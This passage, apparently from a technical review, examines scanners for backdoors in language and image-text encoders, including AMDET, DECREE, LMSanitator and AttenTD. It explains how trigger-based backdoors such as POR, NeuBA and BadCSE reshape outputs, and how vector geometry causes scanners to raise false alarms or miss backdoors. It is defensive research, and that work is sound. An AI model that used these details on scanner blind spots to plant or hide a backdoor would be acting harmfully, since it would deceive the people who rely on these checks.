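The comparison provides little evidence about LMSanitator as published, because Zhao and colleagues rebuilt it to search for discrete tokens, which removes its central idea, and ran it for at most 100 rounds instead of 1,000. The results do suggest that Patronus searches for words better than this modified version of LMSanitator.

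Patronus returns text, which a user can check by hand and remove from incoming messages, but the user has to search for the right kind of text. One mode searches for single tokens, and another searches a list of 7,000 words. When Zhao and colleagues used the wrong mode for the trigger, Patronus missed every POR backdoor and caught only some of the NeuBA ones. In one case, the word search returned eight harmless words, including "flabbergasted", and classified the model as clean, while the token search found all six planted triggers. Running both modes is therefore safer.

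Work on label-based inversion has also continued. *CSO-LLM* reports that its discrete search clearly outperformed the older methods on versions of Qwen3 and Flan-T5, especially for the three-word trigger "Tell me seriously". But the search relies on classes, so it can't be applied directly to a raw encoder.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) includes a label-free search for the encoders that search engines use to match questions with documents. It trains a single vector *u* in front of each question and compares its effect on the suspect encoder with its effect on a clean reference. Let *D*(*x*, *u*) be 1 minus the cosine similarity between the suspect's outputs with and without *u*, and let *D*₀(*x*, *u*) be the same for the reference. The search minimises

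−E[ *D*(*x*, *u*) − 0.5 *D*₀(*x*, *u*) ] + 0.01 Ω(*u*),

where Ω penalises vectors whose length is far from the average in the embedding table. An inserted vector that changes both encoders' outputs by 0.6 scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. One that changes the suspect's by 0.6 and the reference's by 0.05 scores 0.575, so the search favours effects that only the suspect shows.

Because this search has no diversity loss, it could in principle pick up the version of BadCSE that reverses each sentence's vector. LMSanitator's diversity filter would reject that version because the triggered outputs stay scattered. But the search could also pick up a harmless difference between the two encoders. *Backdoor in the Loop* uses the trained vector to score incoming questions, by comparing it with the embeddings of their tokens, and not to decide whether the encoder has a backdoor.

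## Scanning with attention patterns and a reference model

The first scanner for encoders that needed no labels was built for images. Feng and colleagues call it DECREE. It trains a small pattern, along with a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The search shrinks the mask as far as it can while keeping the average cosine similarity between the outputs for different stamped images above 0.99. DECREE's test statistic is the size of the resulting trigger, as a fraction of the largest size an input image can have:

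(sum of the trigger's values) / (largest possible sum for an image).

A clean encoder can also be made to give the same output for every image, but only with a much larger change. DECREE therefore flags an encoder if the fraction is below 0.1. It caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and flagged two of 111 clean ones, taking 15 to 20 seconds per encoder.

Feng and colleagues note that DECREE doesn't handle text triggers, because words are discrete. An image trigger can shrink gradually, by covering fewer pixels or getting fainter, but a token is either in the text or not. Trigger length is a poor substitute for size, since attackers plant both single words and whole phrases. Searching over embeddings doesn't help either, because one inserted vector can influence every other token through attention and has no obvious equivalent of covering 4% of a picture.

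### Tokens that become alike

AMDET, the scanner that Wang and colleagues introduced in late 2025, looks for text triggers in image-and-text models by scanning the text encoder. In CLIP, the best known of these models, OpenAI trained an image encoder and a text encoder to give matching vectors to a picture and its caption.

The scans described so far compare the outputs for different sentences. AMDET mainly compares the tokens within one text. If the encoder's output vectors for a text are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, their similarity is

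Sim = (1/*n*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Wang and colleagues measured this on 375 clean and 375 triggered texts for each of three kinds of model. Triggered texts scored clearly higher, typically around 0.8. The researchers call this effect feature assimilation.

The score depends on text length because the sum also compares each token with itself. If every pair of different tokens has a cosine of 0.2, a text of four tokens scores 0.40 and a text of 20 scores 0.24. The sum also seems to include the padding tokens that fill short texts up to a fixed length, so computing it without padding may give different values.

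Wang and colleagues trace assimilation to attention. In each layer, a token receives a weighted average of "value vectors" computed from the tokens it attends to. In a clean CLIP model, most of the weight goes to a marker at the start of the text. In a backdoored model given the prompt "zzzz a man with glasses", most of the weight went to the trigger, "zzzz". During backdoor training, this shift happened at almost the same time as the rise in similarity.

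But tokens in clean text also attend mostly to one token, and they stay different from each other. Wang and colleagues' proposition depends on the size of the value vectors. Suppose two tokens each put 90% of their attention on the same token and the other 10% on two different words, one for each token, whose value vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1).

| Token that gets 90% of the attention | Its value vector | First result | Second result | Cosine |
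| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start token | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0.1) | (0.09, −0.1) | −0.10 |
| Trigger | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.98 |

The start token's value vector is so short that the remaining 10% of the attention still determines the output, whereas the trigger's value vector is long enough to dominate it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) gives a similar account of clean generative models, in which attending to the first token keeps the other tokens from mixing too much.

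In general, let ε be the attention paid to all other tokens divided by the attention paid to the dominant one. The cosine is then below 1 by an amount of order ε in clean text and ε² in triggered text, or roughly 0.1 and 0.01 when ε = 0.1. The proposition assumes the concentrated attention and the sizes of the value vectors, so it explains assimilation where those conditions hold but doesn't show that every backdoor must create them. It also covers only attention's contribution, which the encoder adds to the vector each token already has, so the effect probably has to build up over several layers.

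### Three losses and a reference model

AMDET inserts one trainable vector *v* after the start token of each clean prompt. Let *f* be the suspect encoder and *f*₀ the reference model, which is the official CLIP or an earlier model from the same family. The search minimises

*L*(*v*) = −Sim(*x* ⊕ *v*) + λ cos( *f*(*x*), *f*(*x* ⊕ *v*) ) + γ cos( *f*(*x* ⊕ *v*), *f*₀(*x* ⊕ *v*) ).

The first term, the assimilation loss, falls as the tokens become more alike. The second, the deviation loss, falls as *v* moves the output away from the original. The third, the anchor loss, falls as the two models' outputs for the same altered text diverge. If *v* exploits a quirk that the suspect inherited from the reference, both models' outputs change in the same way and the anchor loss stays high, but it falls if *v* exploits a backdoor planted later, because that affects only the suspect.

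How much this helps depends on the weights λ and γ, which Wang and colleagues give as 0.1 when they define the loss but as 1 when they describe the experiments. Suppose an inherited quirk and a planted backdoor both produce a similarity of 0.9 and a deviation cosine of −0.1, but the anchor cosine is 0.95 for the quirk and 0.1 for the backdoor. With weights of 1, the losses are −0.05 and −0.90, which are easy to tell apart. With weights of 0.1, they are −0.82 and −0.90. The printed assimilation loss also sums over all token pairs without averaging, which would make either weight almost irrelevant. Anyone reimplementing AMDET should follow the published code instead of the formula.

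The search runs on 4,000 prompts written for image generators. AMDET flags the model as soon as *v* passes three tests on separate prompts. The similarity among tokens must exceed 0.8 in at least 99% of these prompts, and the new output must have a negative cosine with the original one in at least 95%. The third test concerns the shape of the loss around *v*.

### The natural backdoor in CLIP

AMDET needs the third test because clean models can pass the other two. When Wang and colleagues ran the search on OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder, they found a vector that made the tokens alike and moved the output far from the original. When they used the vector in prompts for an image generator built on a CLIP text encoder, the generator produced nearly the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt described.

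They call this a natural backdoor and compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a model on almost any input. Calling it natural requires trusting OpenAI, which trained CLIP on 400 million uncurated image-text pairs and hasn't released them, so nobody outside can fully rule out poisoned data. The researchers also fed the vector directly into the model, so the experiment doesn't show that any real text could have the same effect.

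To tell natural backdoors from planted ones, AMDET looks at a two-dimensional slice of the loss:

*H*(α, β) = *L*(*v* + αδ + βη).

The direction δ follows the negative gradient at *v*, and η is perpendicular to δ. At each point of a grid, AMDET estimates the second derivatives from neighbouring points and computes the two eigenvalues of the resulting 2 × 2 matrix, which measure how the surface curves. Both eigenvalues are positive everywhere in a bowl such as α² + β², but only one is in a saddle such as α² − β². AMDET treats the backdoor as planted if at least 80% of the eigenvalues across the grid are positive, because Wang and colleagues found smooth bowls in backdoored models and irregular surfaces in clean ones.

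Their explanation is that the attacker's training makes a planted feature a local minimum of the loss, while a natural one needn't be a minimum, so the surface around it may slope. This isn't convincing, because a constant slope doesn't affect second derivatives, and the same search finds both kinds of vector, so it could settle at a minimum in either case. The experimental evidence is stronger. Raising the required share from 60% to 90% raised precision (the share of flagged models that are backdoored) from 63% to 78%, but lowered recall (the share of backdoored models that AMDET flags) from 100% to 90%. So curvature helps, but the test still flags many clean models.

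### Results on 3,600 models

Wang and colleagues backdoored 1,800 text encoders, using triggers of 1 to 15 tokens, and fine-tuned another 1,800 on ordinary image captions. Some attacks tied the trigger to the vector of a chosen text, and others to the vector of a chosen image.

| Encoder | Target | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds per scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | text | 87.3% | 91.7% | 89.4% | 377 |
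| CLIP | image | 87.7% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 336 |
| LongCLIP | text | 88.3% | 98.0% | 92.9% | 221 |
| LongCLIP | image | 87.9% | 94.7% | 91.1% | 293 |
| SigLIP | text | 100% | 79.7% | 88.7% | 386 |
| SigLIP | image | 100% | 78.7% | 88.1% | 333 |
| Average | | 91.9% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 336 |

The F1 scores are similar, but the kinds of error differ between encoders. AMDET never flagged a clean SigLIP model but missed a fifth of the backdoored ones. On CLIP and LongCLIP, it missed fewer backdoored models but flagged some clean ones. If the clean models were divided evenly among the six rows, it flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP and LongCLIP models. These were all fine-tuned copies of public models, so the false-positive rate could be higher for encoders that differ more from the reference.

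A scan takes about five and a half minutes on an RTX 4090 graphics card. Trigger length makes little difference. On CLIP, recall stayed above 90% for triggers of up to 15 tokens, which are far too long to find with a vocabulary sweep. Recall was lower, around 80%, when the researchers varied the number of single-token triggers in a model from one to five. The search also worked with image captions and with sentences written by ChatGPT, with recall above 92% for both, but the output it recovered then matched the real trigger's output less closely, with a cosine similarity of around 0.7 instead of 0.89.

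Wang and colleagues also removed each loss in turn.

| Losses used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 75.7% | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| Without anchor | none flagged correctly | 0% | 0% |
| Without assimilation | 65.4% | 48.6% | 55.8% |
| Without deviation | 55.8% | 100% | 71.6% |

Without the reference model, AMDET found no backdoors, probably because the search then converges on natural features, which the curvature test rejects.

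Precision with all three losses is about 76% here, compared with 87% for CLIP in the main results, although the stated thresholds and number of prompts are the same. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The mix of models is a plausible explanation, because precision falls when a test set contains more clean models for each backdoored one. The main figures for text targets are consistent with 275 hits and 40 false alarms in a test set with 300 backdoored models, while the ablation figures are consistent with 146 hits and 47 false alarms in one with 150.

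The published numbers don't show whether the ablations used 300 clean models or 150, so 13% is best read as an optimistic estimate of the false positive rate for CLIP. If both tests used 300, the rates were 13% and 16%, and the scanner behaved much the same in each. If the ablations used 150, their rate was 31%, and something else must have changed, perhaps the loss weights.

### What carries over to BERT

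Nobody seems to have tested AMDET on BERT or RoBERTa. The closest evidence is probably from SigLIP, whose text encoder lets every token attend to every other, as BERT does. In CLIP's text encoder, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The SigLIP results suggest that AMDET doesn't depend on this restriction, although the recovered outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the real triggers' outputs.

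Other scanners for image-and-text models are less useful for text encoders because they search for image triggers. *SEER* searches for an image trigger and its target text together, and *InverTune* (2025) recovers image triggers to remove them. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) addresses backdoors that an outside provider has hidden in a trained prompt, leaving the encoders intact. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that triggers take over a model's attention, but in image encoders. Their method masks more and more of an image and checks for a sudden jump in the output, so it tests individual inputs rather than the model.

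In *Obliviate*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) observed unusually high attention to triggers in BERT and RoBERTa models with several kinds of task-agnostic backdoor, though the pattern varied between layers and texts. High attention alone is weak evidence of a trigger. When they deleted every token whose attention exceeded a threshold, accuracy on clean text dropped considerably.

More detailed measurements exist for classifiers backdoored to output a chosen label when the input contains a trigger. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) looked for attention heads in which most tokens attend mainly to the same token, and checked whether a trigger drew that attention to itself. The table shows the share of models with at least one such head, as a range over four sentiment datasets.

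| Where the attention head normally focuses | Backdoored models | Clean models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separators ([CLS], [SEP], comma, full stop) | 80–93% | 0–1% |
| Words of praise or criticism | 74–82% | 5–16% |
| Other words | 81–91% | 12–28% |

*Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) similarly reports attention heads fixed on the trigger in about 94% of 95 backdoored models and in none of 94 clean ones. But attention explains only part of the backdoor's effect. When Lyu and colleagues disabled all the affected heads, accuracy on triggered texts rose by only 22 to 32 percentage points, so the classifiers still got most of those texts wrong.

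A BERT version of AMDET would have to add up the attention to several tokens, rather than only check whether attention has moved away from the start token. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), BERT's deeper layers send much of their surplus attention to [SEP] as well as [CLS], and *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) adds full stops to the list. The concentration is also weaker in BERT's first layer, where *What are you sinking?* (2025) puts it at 32%, compared with 80–90% in typical generative models.

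The threshold of 0.8 for similarity among tokens is a bigger problem. *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured almost the same quantity in clean models fine-tuned to answer questions. In the last layer of RoBERTa and ALBERT, the average cosine between different tokens was above 0.9. Such models would pass AMDET's assimilation test without a trigger. A user could instead measure how much an insertion raises the similarity, but a model that starts at 0.9 leaves little room for an increase.

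Some backdoors may not cause assimilation. The standard version of POR, by Shen and colleagues, moves only the [CLS] output. In a text of 20 tokens, [CLS] takes part in only 39 of the 400 comparisons, so the average would hardly change. More promising targets are NeuBA, which doesn't hold the other tokens' outputs in place, and the version of POR that ties the trigger to the average of all the outputs.

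The reference model is another limitation. A clean original may not exist, and even when it does, the two models need compatible embeddings, because the same *v* goes into both, and comparable outputs. The user can check whether the outputs are comparable by running ordinary sentences through both models. If harmless biomedical training has already reduced the cosine between them to 0.2, for example, the anchor loss is low whatever *v* is and no longer separates inherited quirks from planted backdoors. AMDET found nothing on CLIP without this loss, so a user with a new architecture or a heavily retrained model can't rely on AMDET.

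The attention measurements may be easier to reuse than AMDET itself. Lyu and colleagues built a detector on them called AttenTD. It inserts 5,486 neutral words into clean reviews and keeps those that flip at least 90% of the labels, along with phrases made from the most effective words. It flags the classifier if any of these candidates also draws attention heads away from their usual focus. AttenTD correctly classified about 94–97% of models. Only the search for candidates needs labels, so with a raw checkpoint, a user could instead sweep the vocabulary for words that make the [CLS] vectors of different sentences converge, then check whether attention heads that normally focus on [SEP] switch to those words. This combination is untested, but it needs neither a reference model nor a fixed threshold for similarity among tokens.

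## Clean models that look backdoored: uneven vector geometry

Scanners for raw encoders look for outputs that are too similar, or that move too far when the user inserts a word. Both tests work best if a clean encoder spreads its vectors evenly, and many don't. Their vectors tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. They also have outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest, which can dominate distance or cosine similarity. Either property can make a clean model look backdoored or hide a backdoor.

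### How similar unrelated words are

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measures anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in different contexts:

*A* = E[ cos( *f*(*x*), *f*(*y*) ) ].

If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, *A* would be 0, and with 768 coordinates few pairs would have a cosine outside ±0.07. Ethayarajh found that *A* was above zero in every layer of BERT and GPT-2 and generally rose with depth. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine between two randomly chosen words was almost 1.

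In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) repeated the measurement on 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and calculated how much each coordinate contributed to the result. Layer 0 is the embedding layer.

| Layer | BERT, average cosine | BERT, share from one coordinate | RoBERTa, average cosine | RoBERTa, share from one coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.07 | 16% | 0.14 | 73% |
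| 1 | 0.15 | 54% | 0.44 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 79% | 0.63 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 78% | 0.67 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.38 | 79% | 0.68 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.69 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 82% | 0.69 | 70% |
| 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.70 | 67% |
| 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 0.75 | 66% |

In the last layer, RoBERTa's average cosine similarity is twice BERT's, and in both models about two thirds of it comes from one of the 768 coordinates. XLNet's average is 0.98 in layer 11, and nearly all of it comes from one coordinate. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates, the average fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of the four models they tested.

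These averages cover all tokens, but scanners usually read the first one, and outlier dimensions often react strongly to position. In layers 2 to 11 of RoBERTa, tokens at the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with each other, compared with 0.56 for tokens at other positions. The first position normally holds RoBERTa's equivalent of [CLS]. A user who scanned one of these layers could see almost total collapse without any trigger, though most scanners read layer 12 instead.

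### The dispute over the cause

Researchers dispute what causes anisotropy, and whether a user should expect it in an unfamiliar checkpoint depends partly on the cause. An early explanation is that it comes from rare words. Training to predict words lowers the scores of all the words that don't fit, and since rare words hardly ever fit, training keeps pushing their vectors in the same direction.

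Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on models that read characters or bytes and so shouldn't have the problem. These models were also clearly anisotropic, as were most of the speech and image transformers. Most convolutional image networks, which don't use attention, were not.

Godey and colleagues therefore suspect that attention itself causes anisotropy. An attention head decides how much weight each token gets by taking dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. It needs large dot products to focus sharply on a few tokens. In checkpoints saved during BERT's training, the average query and the average key drifted along a shared line, in the same or opposite directions, while attention became sharper. But Godey and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation and that they haven't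 shown sharp attention requires anisotropy.

Attention doesn't make anisotropy inevitable. In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the large Pythia models, which are generative transformers, have isotropic vectors, which spread evenly in all directions.

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) also attribute anisotropy partly to word frequency. They argue that the embeddings of frequent words vary less during training, which hides some of the curvature in the space of meanings and favours a few dominant directions. The correlation between a word's frequency and this variation was about −0.5 in generative models but only −0.2 and 0.1 in two sizes of EuroBERT, a recent encoder, so the evidence is much weaker for encoders. None of these explanations predicts how anisotropic a particular checkpoint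 will be, but a user can measure that in minutes with a thousand random pairs.

### Why a few coordinates are so large

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, traced BERT's outlier dimensions to the normalisation step at the end of each layer. This step rescales the vector to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, giving *x̂*, and then computes each output coordinate *j* as

*y*ⱼ = γⱼ *x̂*ⱼ + βⱼ,

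where γⱼ and βⱼ are learned weights. If both are unusually large, coordinate *j* tends to be large whatever the text. Kovaleva and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier if both weights were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. The uncased BERT-base has two, numbers 308 and 381. A user can run this check on a checkpoint without processing any text.

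They then set the weights for these two coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, which changed 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters. BERT's loss on predicting hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. In models already fine-tuned for a task, the change lowered scores by 21 points on SST-2 and 44 on a test of sentence similarity. When they zeroed the weights before fine-tuning, the models mostly recovered and lost no more than three points on any task.

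Timkey and van Schijndel seem to contradict this, because they found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity don't dominate the model's word predictions. But they zeroed coordinates in only one layer at a time, and only in the last four layers. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that zeroing the outliers in the last layer alone did little harm. These coordinates apparently matter for the model's internal calculations but have little direct effect on its final output. A user can safely rescale or drop them in the recorded output vectors, but zeroing them inside the network would mean scanning a damaged model.

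### How one coordinate distorts a test

Take two output vectors, (1, −1, 1, −1, 35) and (1, 1, −1, −1, 25). The first four coordinates are unrelated, since their products add up to 0. But the cosine of the full vectors is

875 / (35.06 × 25.08) ≈ 0.995.

Suppose that, on clean text, the first four coordinates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the fifth has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5. Standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, changes the vectors to (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1, −1), and their cosine falls to −0.2.

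A scanner with a threshold of 0.9 would wrongly flag the raw vectors as collapsed if they came from two different sentences. If they came from one sentence with and without a trigger, it would wrongly report that the trigger had no effect.

Mean squared error has a similar weakness. Suppose an encoder has 767 ordinary coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean text, and one outlier coordinate with a standard deviation of 20. Suppose also that an ordinary word shifts only the outlier, while a trigger shifts the other 767 coordinates.

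| Inserted word | Shift in each ordinary coordinate | Shift in the outlier | Raw error | Error after standardising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary word | 0 | 20 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| Trigger | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The ordinary word looks twice as suspicious as the trigger on the raw numbers. The spread ratio from the vocabulary sweep can fail in the same way. If a trigger fixed all 767 ordinary coordinates but left the outlier free to vary, the typical distance between sentences would fall only to about √(400/592) = 0.82 of its earlier value, compared with 0.04 after standardising.

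How much this matters depends on the attack. POR's target vectors have a 1 or −1 in every coordinate, including the outliers. If an outlier is normally around 30, replacing it with 1 moves the vector a long way, which makes the attack easier to detect. BadCSE copies the vector of a real sentence, which presumably has the usual value in that coordinate. UOR learns its target vectors, so they may also have the usual value there. Raw distances could therefore work well on POR and poorly on BadCSE and UOR.

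How much one coordinate dominates a comparison between vectors also depends on the layer and the measure. In BERT's last layer, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate that contributed most to the cosine, and the remaining 767 explained only 21% of the variation in the original cosines. When they repeated the test with straight-line distance, removing the coordinate with the highest variance, the rest explained 99%. A coordinate that is large but steady cancels out when one vector is subtracted from another, but not in a cosine, so distance is probably the safer measure for this layer. In layer 11, the figures were 5% for cosine and 43% for distance, so neither measure is reliable there without correction.

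### Massive activations and attention sinks

Generative models have even larger outliers, called massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their size hardly depends on the text. The tokens that carry them also tend to be attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning.

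*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how these values make vectors nearly constant. One or two early blocks add the huge values to a token's vector, where they stay until a late block cancels them. Before each block in between, a normalisation step divides the vector by its length. Suppose two of 4,096 coordinates are 1,000 and the rest are around 1. The two large values make up 99.8% of the squared length, so the normalised vector is almost the same whatever the other 4,094 values are.

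*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and make later representations less diverse. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) describes a model with attention sinks at positions 0, 20 and 21, all of which have unusually large values in the same coordinates. Tokens at different positions in a clean model can therefore have very similar vectors, which resembles the assimilation that Wang and colleagues look for.

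A gradient search might even create this effect. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), massive activations appear once a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward block exceeds a threshold. A search that inserts a trainable vector could push this coordinate past that threshold and create a new sink in a clean model. Nobody seems to have checked whether this causes false alarms or is related to the natural backdoor in CLIP.

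These findings may not apply to BERT. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* shows that massive activations and sinks occur together because the models normalise vectors before each block, and that changing this can remove the massive activations while leaving the sinks. BERT and RoBERTa normalise after each block. BERT has sinks, which *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports stay at fixed positions, but BERT's outliers come from the normalisation weights described above. In newer encoders that normalise first, the middle layers need particular care because the massive activations disappear before the output.

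### Corrections and their costs

The simplest correction is to subtract the average cosine of random pairs from every measured similarity, as Ethayarajh does. If random pairs average 0.99, two outputs with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair. But subtracting this average doesn't stop one coordinate from dominating the measurement.

Subtracting the mean vector from every output helps if the outliers are large but vary little. It fails if they also vary a lot, as Timkey and van Schijndel found in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. In the five-number example, subtracting the mean alone changes the cosine from 0.995 to −0.86, because the fifth coordinate still dominates. It does not change straight-line distances, because the mean cancels when one vector is subtracted from another.

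Standardising also corrects for the variation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. Standardising worked best, improving the match at every layer of the four models except the early layers of BERT.

Standardising for a scan requires means and standard deviations that are calculated from clean sentences and then kept fixed. Calculating them from triggered outputs would subtract the target vector and erase the evidence. They also have to come from the same type of output that the scan tests, because [CLS] vectors can have very different averages from those of other tokens. The divisor should have a minimum value because some coordinates barely vary. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.001, a harmless shift of 0.01 counts as ten standard deviations.

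Another method subtracts the mean and then removes the top principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, which generally helped, but RoBERTa's last layer still matched human ratings poorly. Removing one worked better there, so the user has to choose the number for each model. This method could also remove part of a backdoor's effect, especially with BadCSE, because some of the movement towards the backdoor's target may lie along the removed directions.

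Whitening keeps all the directions but rescales them to have equal variance and no correlation. Godey and colleagues mention it among several ways to reduce anisotropy. Whitening requires estimating how every pair of coordinates varies together, which takes 295,296 numbers for 768 coordinates. The 2,000 sentences that Wei and colleagues used would give poor estimates for the directions with the least variation, which whitening magnifies most. A gradient search might then produce a large distance from noise.

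Comparing vectors by rank or sign avoids these estimates. Replacing each value with its rank within the vector gives the largest coordinate rank 768, one above the next largest, however large it was. This improved the match with human ratings in every layer of all four models, though often by less than standardising did. With signs, each coordinate counts equally. Wei and colleagues say that the signs of clean outputs are random, in which case two clean vectors would agree on about 384 of 768 signs. One outlier hardly changes that number, but a shared drift in many coordinates would raise it, so a user should measure the agreement between clean vectors before relying on sign matches. Both methods discard magnitudes, and neither works directly in a gradient search, because a small change in a value usually leaves its rank and sign unchanged.

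The last option is to run the same test on a clean reference model with the same architecture. If both models show the same degree of collapse, the cause is probably ordinary geometry. The comparison should use overall statistics instead of individual coordinates. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the BERT-base checkpoints from Google and Hugging Face have outliers in different positions, some with opposite signs.

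### Evidence from scanners

No study seems to have measured how anisotropy or outlier dimensions affect the error rates of backdoor scanners, or whether any of these corrections would lower them, so the link to scanning is an inference from the geometry. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) found in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* that making vectors more isotropic didn't consistently improve performance across models and tasks, but they didn't test backdoor detection.

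Uneven vector geometry could plausibly make LMSanitator flag a clean model. Its distance loss is a raw mean squared error, so at the BERT-base threshold of −0.2, a shift of √(0.2 × 768) ≈ 12.4 in a single coordinate is enough to meet the threshold. The diversity filter weights every coordinate equally, so one outlier can't satisfy it. But the filter also uses raw values, so a clean model whose ordinary coordinates barely vary could still pass it.

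The false alarms are consistent with this, since LMSanitator flagged some clean RoBERTa-base models but no clean BERT-base ones, and RoBERTa is the more anisotropic of the two. But two encoders are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in their training and in the thresholds LMSanitator used.

A user can test the inference on the suspect checkpoint by calculating the displacement and spread ratio from the raw outputs and again from standardised outputs. If a candidate word looks suspicious only in the raw outputs, an outlier dimension is the likely cause. If it looks suspicious only in the standardised outputs, the user should check whether the effect comes from many coordinates or from a few that barely vary on clean text.

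## Setting thresholds and judging a scanner's verdict

A scanner gives each checkpoint a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The scores of clean and backdoored models can overlap even after corrections for uneven geometry, so choosing a threshold usually means trading false alarms against misses. The probability that an alarm is correct depends on both error rates and on how common backdoored checkpoints are.

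### How often an alarm is right

In the test by Wei and colleagues, LMSanitator, which searches for the attacker's target vector, flagged 29 of 480 clean models and missed 40 of 480 backdoored ones. Its false positive rate *f* was 6.0%, its miss rate 8.3% and its detection rate *d* 91.7%. Of its 469 alarms, 440 (94%) were correct. But half the models in the test had a backdoor, and the share on a public repository is presumably far smaller.

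If a share *p* of checkpoints has a backdoor, Bayes' rule gives

P(backdoored | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose someone scans 100,000 public checkpoints and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scan flags about 92 of the 100 backdoored checkpoints, but also about 6,040 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 1.5% of the flagged checkpoints have a backdoor. If one in 100 has a backdoor and the scanner's error rates stay the same, that share rises to about 13%.

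Nobody knows what share of public models contain backdoors, but *CLIBE* (2024) provides a small piece of evidence. It describes a scanner for backdoors in fine-tuned classifiers that are triggered by writing styles or sentence patterns, and reports a scan of 49 language models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month. The scanner flagged three. Two scored just past the threshold and made few mistakes when the researchers tried likely triggers on them. The third, a BERT toxicity classifier with over 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts with one kind of machine-written ending. The researchers suspect a backdoor, though the result doesn't prove that anyone planted one. Even if someone did, one case in 49 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%.

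A user can often choose a better starting probability that an encoder is backdoored than the repository-wide average. This probability should be much lower for an official release from a well-known laboratory than for an anonymous copy of it.

The 6.0% also applies only when the user scans a single encoder output. LMSanitator's false positive rate was 10% for [CLS], 3.3% for [MASK] and 0.8% for ordinary tokens. A user who doesn't know which output the attacker chose has to scan all three. The chance of at least one false alarm is then between 10% and 14%, depending on how much the errors overlap. If one checkpoint in 100 has a backdoor and the detection rate stays the same, only 6% to 9% of alarms are correct.

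### What a second test adds

An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, *d*/*f*, which is about 15 for LMSanitator. An alarm from a second test with the same error rates multiplies them by 15 again, but only if the second test's mistakes are independent of the first's. If half of the clean models that set off a false alarm on the first test also set one off on the second, the second alarm multiplies the odds by only 0.917/0.5, or about 1.8.

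| Share with a backdoor | Right after one alarm | Right after two alarms, independent errors | Right after two alarms, overlapping errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 19% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 70% | 22% |
| 1 in 10 | 63% | 96% | 76% |

Requiring two alarms also increases the number of misses. With independent errors, both tests catch only 84% of backdoored models.

Running LMSanitator again from different starting points is therefore a poor second test, because a clean model with unusual geometry may well produce another false positive. The two-threshold check by Zhao and colleagues inserts a suspected word into real text and measures how the outputs move and converge. Using real text makes it a better second test, but it also relies on the output vectors, so the same geometry might cause false positives in both.

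The most independent evidence probably comes from testing how the backdoor affects a task. The user could find a string that seems to activate the backdoor, train a head on the frozen encoder, and check whether adding the string to new texts forces one label.

### Choosing the threshold

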